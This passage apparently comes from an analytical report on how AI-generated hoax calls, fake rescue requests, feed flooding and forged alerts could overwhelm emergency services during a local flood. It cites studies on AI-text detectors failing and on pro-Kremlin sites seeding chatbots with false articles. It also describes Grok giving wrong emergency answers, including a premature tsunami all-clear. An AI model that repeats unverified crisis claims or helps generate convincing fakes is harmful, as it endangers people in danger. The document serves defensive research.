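Suppose the county has ten call-takers, calls last two minutes on average, and four calls arrive each minute. On average, eight call-takers are busy and two are free, and the mean wait is about 25 seconds. If someone adds 0.8 false calls a minute, a 20% increase, the average number of busy call-takers rises to 9.6 and the number free falls to 0.4. Callers are then twice as likely to have to wait, and the average wait among those callers is five times as long. The mean wait for all callers rises to about 4.3 minutes, with about 21 people on hold at any moment instead of one or two.

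| Calls per minute | Capacity in use | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 80% | 41% | 25 seconds |
| 4.4 | 88% | 61% | 1 minute |
| 4.8 | 96% | 86% | 4.3 minutes |
| 4.9 | 98% | 93% | 9.3 minutes |
| 5.0 or more | 100% | Nearly everyone waits | Keeps growing |

The wait grows so steeply because calls arrive unevenly. A busy few minutes leave a backlog, which the call-takers clear when things are quieter. They clear it quickly when there are two call-takers to spare, but with almost nobody to spare, the next rush arrives before they have finished.

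The length of the false calls matters as much as their number. If each one takes more than two and a half minutes, calls arrive faster than the ten call-takers can handle them, and the queue grows until the false calls stop. A hoax that needs careful questioning therefore does more damage than one a call-taker can dismiss in ten seconds.

Real emergency centres differ from the model in several ways. Some callers give up, which shortens the queue, but they may be in serious trouble and many will redial. Call-takers can deal with urgent calls first if they can recognize them quickly, and some centres pass calls they can't answer to a neighbouring one. The 4.3 minutes is a long-run average, and a queue this close to capacity takes hours to reach it, so half an hour of false calls would do less damage than the table suggests.

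The model also assumes that genuine calls keep arriving at the same rate, which they don't in a disaster. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (Zou, Liao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Houston's 911 system received more than 56,000 calls in 15 hours during Hurricane Harvey in August 2017, compared with about 8,000 on a usual day. That is about 11 times the usual hourly rate, even without an attack. At that point the formula no longer applies. If call-takers can't recognize false calls before answering, each false call they answer takes the place of a real one.

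A sender may be able to overload the emergency line without ringing it. Suppose 10,000 phones receive the forged text about the south road, and 2% of recipients ring the county within an hour to check it, which is ordinary milling. That adds 200 calls, or 3.3 a minute, to a centre that can handle less than one extra call a minute. The callers are all real and honest, so detecting fake callers wouldn't solve the problem. A separate information line and a quick public correction would help.

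### Hoax calls

*Swatting* means making a hoax report of an emergency, such as a shooting or a bomb, to draw a large police response to a particular place. In an August 2026 notice, the FBI describes a shift from private victims to schools, hospitals, government buildings and other public places, and coordinated calls that target many locations at once. It warns that these calls distract emergency staff from real emergencies and can lead to injuries or deaths.

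Overloading emergency lines does not require AI. NPR (2022) reported that a single internet phone number had called 125 places in 19 states, 92% of them schools and emergency services, sometimes within four seconds of hanging up on the last. In 2023, Motherboard reported on a swatter who used a computer-generated voice. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects, and that the resulting calls are remarkably believable.

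AI could let one person keep up many more hoax calls at once and make each one harder to recognize. The FBI's warning signs include callers who can't answer detailed questions, mispronounce local street names or sound as if they are reading a script. The notice doesn't mention AI, but a good synthetic caller might show none of these signs. The FBI also lists the absence of other witnesses, since a real emergency usually brings several calls. This sign can still expose a single hoax call, but it fails if the hoaxer also generates calls from fake witnesses.

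Swatters usually want to send police to one address, so their hoax calls are only indirect evidence of what would happen if someone tried to overload an emergency centre. But the calls do show that trained staff can't reliably identify a convincing hoax by listening to it.

Some people who make false emergency reports believe them. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) describes a 911 call made in late 2025 by a woman in Lawrence, Kansas. Someone using her mother's phone number had told her that her mother was being threatened with a gun, and she could hear what sounded like her mother's voice. Police tracked the mother's phone to her workplace, saw it start to move and pulled over a car, but the threat was an AI scam. Questioning the daughter to see whether she was lying would not have exposed the scam, because she believed what she reported.

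### The bridge at Lancaster

A magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England one night in December 2025. A picture that seemed to show the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged then spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The delays affected 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was undamaged, and the picture was probably AI-generated.

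According to the Department for Transport's *Railways* (2025), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, Network Rail treated the image like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public. It stopped trains and sent staff to look, while also checking drivers' reports, CCTV and structural monitoring systems. Futurism, by contrast, wrote that rail officials took the image at face value.

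The trains would have stopped in either case. An earthquake had just happened, the picture was plausible, and letting a train onto a broken bridge could have killed many people. Network Rail was probably right to spend 90 minutes checking, even if its staff thought the picture was likely fake.

The Lancaster case also shows that a single image can cause disruption when it reaches an organization that has to act on it. The disruption was modest because Network Rail had only one bridge to inspect. If someone had posted pictures of ten damaged bridges, Network Rail would have needed ten inspections, and a shortage of inspectors can delay a response just as a shortage of call-takers can. Cameras and sensors on the bridges would then be far more useful, because one person in a control room could check several bridges in a few minutes.

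### Checking 20,000 emails

A California regulator's experience outside an emergency shows how hard it is to verify messages in bulk. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules that would have discouraged gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most agenda items attract a handful of comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

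Staff became suspicious and contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. The agency couldn't draw a conclusion about the rest. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, so the case is better evidence about mass messaging than about AI.

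The agency had contacted fewer than 1% of the senders. Contacting all of them at five minutes each would take one person about ten months of full-time work, and at the same response rate fewer than 600 would reply. An air regulator can postpone a vote, but the river town's emergency managers have only until nine o'clock. They also can't treat a missing reply as a sign of fraud, because someone stranded on a roof may have a dead phone.

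### Rescue requests on social media

When Houston residents couldn't get through to 911 during Hurricane Harvey, many posted their addresses on Twitter and other platforms. Local police and fire departments reached only 3,000 of the about 10,000 residents who needed rescue. Volunteers read the posts and sent help because emergency agencies could not monitor so many messages, according to *Intelligent Agent for Hurricane Emergency Identification and Text Information Extraction* (2021).

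Houston police had asked people not to tweet rescue requests. ITBusiness.ca's *Tweet analysis could pinpoint where to send emergency help in disasters* explains that responders can't automatically trace a tweet to a place or a person as they can a phone call. Even so, in a survey of 195 people who had asked for rescue on Twitter, 91% said it was very or extremely useful. An emergency service that ignored these posts to avoid hoaxes would also ignore people who had no other way to ask for help.

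Zou and colleagues studied tweets that gave a Houston-area postcode and found 824 separate requests they could map. About half of all the requests either lacked important information or didn't include the tags and account names that rescuers were searching for. An LLM could easily produce a false request with a full address, a clear description of the family and the right hashtags, so a volunteer who favours complete requests may end up choosing fakes over real ones.

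Researchers have tried to automate the search for rescue requests on social media. In *VictimFinder*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2022) trained ten models to recognize these requests, using 3,191 hand-labelled tweets from Hurricane Harvey. The best model found about 93% of the requests in the test set, and about 90% of the tweets it picked out were requests. A live feed would contain far more irrelevant posts, so a smaller share of the tweets it picked out would be requests. Zhou and colleagues warn that they trained and tested the models only on English tweets from a single hurricane.

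VictimFinder would have saved volunteers a lot of reading in 2017. But it only detects whether a post asks for rescue, not whether anyone at the address needs it. A well-written false request should pass easily and would then go onto the same map as the real ones. Enough of them could make dry streets look like they need rescue and draw boats away from flooded ones.

### Can software recognize AI-written posts?

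An obvious answer is to put a second filter in front of the first, one that removes posts written by AI. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested how well this would work. They built a dataset of 12,000 short texts from 3,000 real social media posts about nine disasters, including Harvey. Each real post appears in four versions:

- the original human post;
- the same post after an AI model had corrected only its spelling, grammar and punctuation;
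- a new post that an AI model wrote from the facts in the original, without seeing its wording;
- that AI-written post with a short expression of fear, sadness, anger or hope added.

The first two versions count as human and the other two as AI. All the AI text came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained further to write disaster posts.

The researchers tested four kinds of detector. OSM-Det is a classifier trained to recognize AI text on social media. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a text's words are more predictable to a language model than expected. Binoculars compares how unpredictable a text is to one model with how unpredictable a second model's predictions are to that same model. The simplest method asks an LLM whether a person or an AI wrote the post. They ran the last three with models from several families.

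The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen AI text as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would score 0.5. For most rows, the researchers set the threshold on separate disasters so that the detector would wrongly flag at most about 5% of human posts, then applied that threshold to the nine test disasters. Where they tried several models, the last two columns show results for the one that caught the most AI posts.

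| Detector | AUROC | AI posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det, original threshold | 0.521 | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| OSM-Det, new threshold | 0.521 | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.421–0.517 | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.417–0.492 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Asking an LLM | 0.402–0.517 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| OSM-Det with a retrained final layer | 0.817 | 28.1% | 1.7% |

Apart from the retrained version, the detectors did about as well as chance. Most scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the AI posts as more human than the human ones. Changing the threshold didn't help. One LLM caught 99.7% of the AI posts at a different threshold, but it also flagged 99.8% of the human posts.

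The retrained detector seemed much better partly because it had learned accidental clues that a forger's posts would not carry. While cleaning the data, the researchers accidentally left a stray retweet marker in about 11% of the AI posts and in none of the human ones. They then built a crude classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, hashtags and that marker. It scored 0.784 at telling original human posts from plain AI ones, higher than the retrained detector's 0.733. After the researchers removed those clues, the retrained detector scored only 0.594.

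Adding an emotional phrase made AI posts even harder to detect. Fast-DetectGPT with one of the better models caught 3.0% of the plain posts but only 1.1% of the emotional ones. False pleas for rescue would presumably be emotional, as real ones are.

Many genuine victims will also use AI, perhaps to correct their spelling or to write in English. Light proofreading did little harm in the study. The same detector wrongly flagged 1.6% of the original human posts and 2.1% of the proofread ones. The proofreading model left about half of the posts unchanged, so the increase amounts to about one extra mistake per 100 edited posts. An LLM judge flagged slightly fewer proofread posts than originals, and even the retrained detector couldn't distinguish between them.

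Zhou and Zhan did not test heavier polishing or translation, which matter more. A grandmother might describe her situation in Vietnamese and ask a chatbot to turn it into an English plea for help. An AI model would have written every word of that plea, and every word would be true. A perfect detector of AI text would flag it, so better detectors could make things worse for people like her if responders discard flagged messages. The AI posts in *CrisisFake* were also built from real reports. The study measures whether software can tell if a person or an AI wrote a post, not whether it can tell if someone needs help.

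Detectors might do somewhat better or worse on real pleas for rescue, since the dataset covers disaster posts in general, including reports of death tolls. But short posts contain little text for any detector to analyze. In 7% of cases, the proofread human post and the plain AI post were identical.

### What a filter throws away

Even a good detector can wrongly flag many real requests when most requests are real. Suppose the county receives 1,000 rescue requests, of which 50 are false and written by AI and 950 are genuine and written by people, and it discards every request the detector flags. The first three rows below use error rates from *CrisisFake*, and the last uses a hypothetical detector that catches far more AI posts than any in the study.

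| Detector | False requests discarded (of 50) | Genuine requests discarded (of 950) | Genuine share of what it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det, original threshold | 20 | 359 | 95% |
| OSM-Det, new threshold | 5 | 64 | 92% |
| OSM-Det, retrained | 14 | 16 | 53% |
| Imaginary: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 45 | 48 | 51% |

Even the imaginary detector would discard more genuine requests than false ones, because there are 19 genuine requests for every false one. It would wrongly flag 5% of the 950 genuine requests, which is about 48 households.

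If a heavy attack made 500 of the 1,000 requests false, the imaginary detector would discard 450 of those and only 25 genuine ones. That might save lives overall, because crews would not be sent to 450 false addresses. The 25 households would still need a way back onto the list, so the county should move flagged requests down the queue, where staff can still see them, instead of discarding them. With the detectors in the study, even this approach would mostly push genuine requests down at random.

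### Defences

Call-takers traditionally check a report by calling back. This confirms that someone answers at the number and lets them ask more questions, but it takes time that is already short. In the earlier example, a one-minute call-back to everyone would raise the load from 9.6 call-takers to 14.4, with only ten on duty. Call-backs are therefore only practical for doubtful reports, and an unanswered call-back shouldn't count against the caller.

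Location checks are quicker when a call includes a reliable position. A centre could give lower priority to calls about the levee that come from another continent. But people far away sometimes report on behalf of others, and several of the Harvey requests came from friends of the people trapped. Checking an address against an official flood map is risky. Zou and colleagues found that 41% of the requests they mapped came from places the federal government rated as having minimal flood risk. Responders would do better to compare requests with estimates of where water is now. Mobley, Sebastian and colleagues (2019) produced such a map for Harvey, estimating the probability of flooding across Harris County and where people were most likely to need immediate help.

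Independent evidence is the most useful check, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the message is. A river gauge, a traffic camera or a crew already on the street can settle many reports in seconds. To get a false report past a gauge or camera, the sender would have to tamper with the equipment. Several witnesses also help, if they are independent and not 30 accounts run by one person. Some true reports will have neither kind of support, such as a call from someone alone in an attic at night, so responders can use corroboration to decide whom to help first but not whom to ignore.

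AI triage software can take over some of the reading by extracting addresses, merging repeated reports of the same incident and putting the most urgent ones in front of a person. It could also answer the hundreds of honest callers who only want to know whether the text about the south road is real, though a recorded message might do that just as well. Ranking reports by how urgent they sound is dangerous because it moves whoever writes the most alarming message to the front of the queue. Zhou and Zhan conclude that AI-text detection should be at most one uncertain signal among several. Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster* reports that systems that look for false content also need regular retraining as the people who produce it change their methods.

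Reserve capacity works without anyone having to identify false calls. In the queueing example, an eleventh call-taker would cut the mean wait under attack from 4.3 minutes to about 49 seconds. A twelfth would cut it to 18 seconds, which is shorter than the wait before the attack. Counties can't keep many trained people idle, but they can have some on call or arrange for another centre to take the overflow. That centre should preferably be far away, because a regional flood or a coordinated wave of hoaxes could keep every nearby centre busy at once.

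## How false messages crowd out official information

The county's alert goes to every phone in the low-lying streets, and other messages can't push it off the screen. But a short alert can't answer every question, so residents look for details in local groups, on the county's social media page, through search engines and, increasingly, from chatbots. In most of these places, the county's posts are a few among hundreds.

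Unlike persuasion, crowding out can happen even when nobody believes the false messages. A resident who scrolls past 40 invented posts about a flood and recognizes every one as false still loses time she could have used to find the county's update. Harmless posts take up just as much space in her feed. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, experts warned that even innocent-looking AI images can drown out updates from verified sources, according to The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates*. Experiments on persuasion can't detect this effect because they show the message to every participant.

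### The chance of seeing an official post

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Treat each post that a resident reads as a random draw from everything posted about the flood, with some posts more likely to come up than others. If official posts make up a share *q* of what the feed shows, and the resident reads *k* posts, the chance *P* that she sees at least one official post is:

$$P = 1-(1-q)^k \qquad\qquad q=\frac{w_o n_o}{w_o n_o + w_r n_r + w_s n_s}$$

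Here *n* is the number of posts from officials (*o*), real residents (*r*) and synthetic accounts (*s*), and *w* is how strongly the feed favours each kind of post. For example, the county might have put up 10 posts and real residents 190, with each person reading 20.

| Situation | Official share of what the feed shows | Chance of seeing an official post |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic posts | 5% | 64% |
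| 800 synthetic posts, treated like all the others | 1% | 18% |
| 800 synthetic posts, each shown twice as often as other posts | 0.6% | 11% |
| 800 synthetic posts, each shown a tenth as often as other posts | 3.6% | 52% |
| 800 synthetic posts, with official posts shown 20 times as often as the rest | 17% | 97% |

The 800 extra posts cut a resident's chance of seeing an official one from 64% to 18%, even though the county posts as much as before. If she reads 60 posts, her chance rises to 45%, but that takes three times as long, and about 48 of those posts will be synthetic.

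How a feed ranks posts matters as much as how many posts there are. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, writes that information now moves through systems that reward engagement more than accuracy. A county post that gives a road and a deadline gives readers little to add. A fake video of the levee bursting attracts comments, and on a platform that counts comments as engagement, even people who write "this is fake" help to spread it. The last row of the table shows what a platform could do. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) proposes a crisis mode for feeds to help reliable information stand out.

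Some residents avoid the problem by going straight to the county's own page, but they have to know it exists and remember it under stress. In a YouGov poll that Full Fact commissioned in March 2026, government department websites were the only source listed that more British adults trusted than distrusted to provide accurate and reliable information. If residents of the river town have similar views, the county's main difficulty is getting them to see its information.

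### Before officials know the facts

At the start of an emergency, officials may not have posted anything yet. In *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026), the emergency management professor Amber Silver says that people in a disaster urgently need facts but have almost no way to get reliable ones. This is the information void that Mileti and Sorensen described in 1990, and it lasts until officials have checked the facts.

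Checking a claim can be slow, as it was at the Lancaster bridge. If a post claims that the levee has already failed at the old mill, the county has to send somebody there to check, although the claim took only a minute to invent. Until the inspector reports back, there are no official posts about the breach for ranking systems to promote. The county could shorten this silence by saying early on that it is checking the report and that the nine o'clock deadline still stands.

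Rumours that fill a gap in official information also affect what people do after the danger has passed. Bittle describes two kinds of rumour that followed the 2023 wildfires on Maui, which killed more than 100 people. Thousands of people shared claims that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon. Other accounts claimed that the Federal Emergency Management Agency would seize the homes of people who applied for emergency aid. The rumour about homes probably did more practical harm, because survivors had to decide that week whether to apply. Bittle adds that federal cuts have now left American agencies short of staff, while the major platforms have scaled back fact-checking and moderation.

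### How the Chinese government distracts with volume

The most detailed evidence that anyone uses sheer volume to distract people comes from China. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) finds that the people who write the government's posts hardly ever argue with anyone. Journalists and academics had believed for years that the government paid these people, known as the "50c party" after a rumoured payment of 50 cents a post, to argue with its critics online.

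King and colleagues relied mainly on emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014. The emails covered two years at the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of 468,461 people in south-east China. Commentators had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 of these posts and traced 99.3% of them to more than 200 government offices, including the sports bureau and the tax bureau. They looked for signs of bots and found none, and they found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents.

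The researchers then sorted the posts by content. In a random sample of 200, none insulted a foreign country or argued about a controversial issue. In the full set, about 80% were what they call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% were praise or suggestions that avoided argument. Posts from similar accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties showed much the same pattern.

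The posts came in bursts, several of which followed events that might have brought crowds onto the streets, which suggests the timing was deliberate. On the evening after riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. About 3,500 more followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi. The office instructed commentators to guide opinion during "emergency events", by which it meant unrest more than floods or fires.

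The estimate of 448 million posts a year scales up from this one district.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked posts in one year | Direct count | 30,215 |
| All such posts in Zhanggong | × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | ÷ (468,461 × 62%) | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi, the surrounding province | × about 20.1 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | ÷ 14.68 million users | 0.7255 |
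| Posts in China | × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

King and colleagues multiplied by 1,031 and divided by 202 to correct for posts missing from the leak. They found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for this work, but only 202 of them appeared in the emails. They assumed the leak had captured the same fraction of all posts.

The total is rough because it assumes that one district represents the whole country and uses two different numbers of internet users for Jiangxi, about 20.1 million in one step and 14.68 million in the next. Applying Zhanggong's rate of 0.531 directly to the whole country would give about 328 million posts. The higher figure is right if internet use in Zhanggong was also well below the national average for cities, which is quite possible. Either way, the operation produced hundreds of millions of posts a year.

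The researchers checked that they had found the right accounts elsewhere in China by posing as ordinary users and privately asking the owners whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for the work. Of those who answered, 59% said yes, which was close to the 57% among people whom the leak had already identified and well above the 19% in a comparison group.

The operation's posts are a small share of everything Chinese people post. A little over half of them went to government websites, which leaves about 212 million among some 80 billion posts on commercial platforms, or about one in 380. (The article's figure of one in 178 matches the full 448 million posts.) Such a small share could hardly distract anyone if spread evenly, so any effect must come from concentrating the posts at particular times and places. An attacker in the river town would concentrate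 messages even more, on one evening and in a few local groups.

King and colleagues argue that huge bursts of irrelevant posts must distract people to some degree, because attention is limited, but they say they could not quantify the effect. Their study is therefore strong evidence of what a government tried, but much weaker evidence that it worked. The Chinese authorities could also delete posts they disliked, whereas a forger can only add to what the county has published.

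Government employees wrote all these posts by hand. Generating 448 million short posts with an LLM would cost about $900,000 at the prices assumed earlier. Few hoaxers have that much to spend, but they would need only a few hundred posts to crowd out official information in a single town.

### Storms that nobody forecast

Commercial publishers already use AI to mass-produce weather warnings for storms that don't exist. *Prebunk* (2026), published in September by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes how the posts work. Each has an AI-generated map of an American state, with a dramatic radar image and the names of the main cities. The caption includes warnings of flash floods, fallen trees and power cuts, and advice to charge phones and avoid flooded roads. The publisher then reuses the post for other states, changing only the names.

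One map showed what looked like a hurricane over Indiana, which is hundreds of miles from the sea. Another, of Florida, appeared when no hurricane was forecast. A third showed a storm named the "Texas Express".

The false posts don't say when the storm will arrive. A post without a date never expires or turns out to be wrong, so its publisher can leave it circulating for months. Readers also can't check it against the official forecast for a particular day. Good official warnings give a time, so a missing date is one of the few signs that can help readers recognize these posts, at least until publishers start adding dates.

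Most of the advice in the posts is sensible, and someone who charges a phone unnecessarily loses nothing. The posts are harmful because their hashtags, such as #IndianaWeather and #FloridaStorm, can mix them in with real forecasts when people look for a state's weather.

Blevins (2026) reports in *Spann warns Alabamians of hurricane disinformation 'cesspool' on social media* that James Spann, a television meteorologist in Alabama, says people publish alarming forecasts to earn money from the funds platforms use to reward popular content. Spann's example was a false post in May 2026 about a "killer hurricane" heading for Florida. Users shared it millions of times, and some people cancelled beach holidays and elective surgery. Blevins does not say that AI produced the post, and a person could have written it in five minutes. But AI lets a publisher make a similar post for every state with little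 effort and see which ones spread.

Spann also pointed out that forecasters have no skill at predicting hurricanes ten days ahead. Careful meteorologists therefore have nothing specific to say about a storm that far off. This leaves a permanent information void in which dishonest publishers can name the city and the hour and face little competition.

A Chinese case shows that automated warnings can compete with official ones even when nobody seems to have set out to deceive. In July 2026, weather officials investigated a public service platform that had texted residents about extreme rain (Wang, 2026, *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处*, *Beijing News*). The platform's software had written the warnings from scattered information on the web and sent them without anyone checking with the local weather office. The warnings differed greatly from the official forecast, and the officials ordered the platform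 to stop. Because the warnings were text messages, they reached people's phones directly, without competing for a place in a feed.

### Asking a chatbot what is happening

Chatbots make the same mistake as the Chinese platform when they answer questions about an event that is still unfolding. They usually search the web, read a few of the results and write a summary. On a well-covered subject, the results include reliable reports and the summary tends to be good. In the first hour of a local emergency, the results may be one old county web page and a dozen rumours. The summary is still fluent and confident, so a reader who doesn't follow the links can't tell how weak its sources are.

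A false post that hardly anyone has seen can still shape the answers people get from a search engine. In *Lies for Clicks*, Starbird (2026), whose team at the University of Washington studies online rumours, traced a false claim that a retired basketball coach had dementia to an AI-generated Facebook post. The post had 25 reactions, one comment and three shares, and it contained obvious mistakes, such as blaming the illness on football injuries. Yet anyone who searched Google for the coach's name and "dementia" got an AI-written answer that repeated the claim and linked to the post. No reliable source had written about the subject, so Google's system had nothing better to summarize.

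Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, has made several such errors in public, where anyone can read its replies to users who ask it to check a post. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok mistook old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan for a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase, the news agency AFP reported that June. It also said a burning building in Nepal probably showed Pakistan's response to Indian strikes. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok declared a deepfake image of the attack authentic, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* (2026).

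Grok has also labeled real images as false. It called a London police video of a protest fake, in a reply that drew two million views. When California's governor shared a photo of National Guard members sleeping on the floor of a building in Los Angeles, Grok misidentified it as a photo from Afghanistan in 2021, according to the Arizona Daily Star. If the river town's sheriff posted a real photo of water coming over the levee, a similar mistake could lead residents to dismiss it.

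A dangerous example comes from the Pacific tsunami of July 2025. After a huge earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula, Hawaii ordered people away from the coast. One of Grok's replies that afternoon indicated that the warning was over. The warning centre in Honolulu kept it in force until after 10.30 that night, and then only downgraded it to an advisory, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). At 9.50 pm, Hawaii Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #1* (2025) still told visitors to stay away from the coastline. The waves were smaller than scientists had predicted, which reduced the danger to anyone who went back early.

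Four minutes after the wrong reply, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Two neighbours who asked it at almost the same time could have received opposite answers. Each would have had what seemed to be an independent source, which would have prolonged the discussion.

These well-publicized failures don't show how often chatbots get breaking news wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gives a better estimate. Over 14 days, the researchers asked several chatbots new questions about the news in six regions and collected 12,600 answers. On average, 88.1% were correct. Without GPT-4o mini, a small older model included for comparison, the average was 91.9%, and the best models reached about 95%. The best systems of 2022 scored roughly 60% on an earlier test of the same kind.

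Stronger models have since replaced these, so the error rate today is probably lower. But the questions came from published news, so somebody had already reported the answers. An evacuation in a small town is harder because the answers may not have been reported yet. If 2,000 residents each asked one question, even a 5% error rate would mislead 100 of them. The researchers suggest that accuracy this high makes the remaining errors more dangerous. People stop checking a chatbot that is nearly always right, whereas they soon learn to double-check one that is wrong 30% of the time.

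### Flooding the web to reach chatbots

An attacker might try to cause such errors by filling the web with false articles, as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network does. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a new article within hours or even minutes of publication, without being retrained.

Two studies from 2025 disagree about how often chatbots repeat false stories spread by the Pravda network. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's stories and found that about a third of the answers repeated them. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and about 8% cited Pravda sites. This happened mostly when the question was about a narrow topic that reliable outlets had hardly covered.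 They concluded that the cause was a lack of reliable sources, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

The wording of the prompts explains some of the gap. Some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false story was true, and others asked for an article promoting it, as a propagandist might. NewsGuard's figure is therefore a better guide to what chatbots can be led to write, while the lower figures are probably closer to what an ordinary user would see.

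If chatbots repeat false stories because accurate sources are missing, emergencies are still a concern, since reliable outlets won't yet have covered a sudden local disaster. A chatbot searching for national news may find hundreds of accurate reports alongside a false one, but at half past six it may find only one accurate alert about the river town's levee. The county could cheaply reduce this risk by publishing a plain web page early and keeping it up to date, so that chatbots can find accurate information when they search.

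### Does the supply of false messages matter?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that the worry about quantity is mistaken because demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and supply matters little. More supply would increase consumption only if false content were scarce or if many people were looking for it and couldn't find it. They say neither is the case, since false stories are already free and plentiful, most people see very few of them, and a small group of very active users reads most of what there is.

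Their argument also relies on limited attention. A false post affects nobody until someone sees it, and AI doesn't increase the number of posts that people can read. Cheaper text also doesn't make it cheaper to reach an audience. In the model above, this corresponds to the row in which the feed shows each synthetic post a tenth as often as the others. The 800 posts then lower the chance of seeing an official one from 64% to 52%, a loss of 12 percentage points instead of 46.

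Events since 2023 have supported those who doubted that generative AI would have large effects on elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen. The operations that AI developers have exposed also fit this view. LKM, for example, produced thousands of articles that found almost no readers.

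Emergencies create sudden demand for information. At five past six, everybody in the river town suddenly wants to read about the levee, including people who normally never look at rumours. EBU's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* describes how, as the storm struck in 2025, accounts posted misleading footage to what the European Broadcasting Union calls an eager audience searching for news of the damage. The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* reports that AFP journalists found dozens of AI-made videos. Some showed Jamaicans partying or jet-skiing and made the storm look less dangerous than it was. The Associated Press reported in KSL's *Phony AI-generated videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media sites* that these and other fakes drew millions of views.

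People seeking news in a crisis aren't looking for misinformation and would welcome accurate reports. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that reliable content is normally so much more common than misleading content that AI would have to boost the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. That ratio describes ordinary life in rich democracies. It doesn't hold during an information void, when there may be only one reliable report, or none, on what people want to know.

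The Melissa case also gives the sceptics some support, because many of the misleading clips were old footage of other storms. One clip, of a roof coming off a house, had already appeared in earlier compilations. Without AI video, viewers might have watched more recycled footage and been no better informed. *Extreme Weather* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, likewise found plenty of misleading material that did not depend on AI. The group collected 300 of the most-liked misleading posts about extreme weather on the main platforms over two years, which had 221 million views in total. Because these were among the most popular posts the group could find, the total is weak evidence of what a typical person saw.

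These view counts don't measure whether anyone missed a warning. Most people who watched the video of sharks in a Jamaican hotel pool were probably far from Jamaica and had no reason to look for a shelter. A better test would be to ask people in the danger zone which official updates they had seen and when, then compare answers from places where false posts were common with answers from places where they were rare.

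Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that false content is easy to find because its details hardly matter, so long as it fits a story that people already want to believe. Someone who distrusts the government, for example, can choose among thousands of posts that confirm that distrust. This argument seems weakest for small, local emergencies. A resident deciding which way to drive needs to know about one road on one evening, and nobody keeps a stock of false claims about that road. Until recently, someone would have had to write them by hand, in a hurry, for an audience of a few thousand. This limited the supply of false messages in local emergencies, and AI generation removes that limit.

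Distribution is still an obstacle, as they say, but chatbots have made it easier to overcome. In 2023 they set aside chatbot errors because they saw no clear way for them to spread and do serious harm. Since then, Grok's mistaken reply about the police video has reached two million views, and Google's search page has shown an invented illness to people who would never have come across the original post. A forger who can't get an account into the neighbourhood group may still reach its members if they ask a chatbot about the south road and his page is the only one that mentions it.

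## Forged orders and how people respond to them

People read a message that seems to come from the county, even when their feeds are crowded. In the river town, the text directing residents to the south road and the recording of a man who sounds like the fire chief are both messages of this kind. The forger needs residents to believe that an official sent them and then to act on them, which is harder than wasting people's time. A successful forgery also does more harm, because people may drive towards the water.

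### Letters, voices and press conferences

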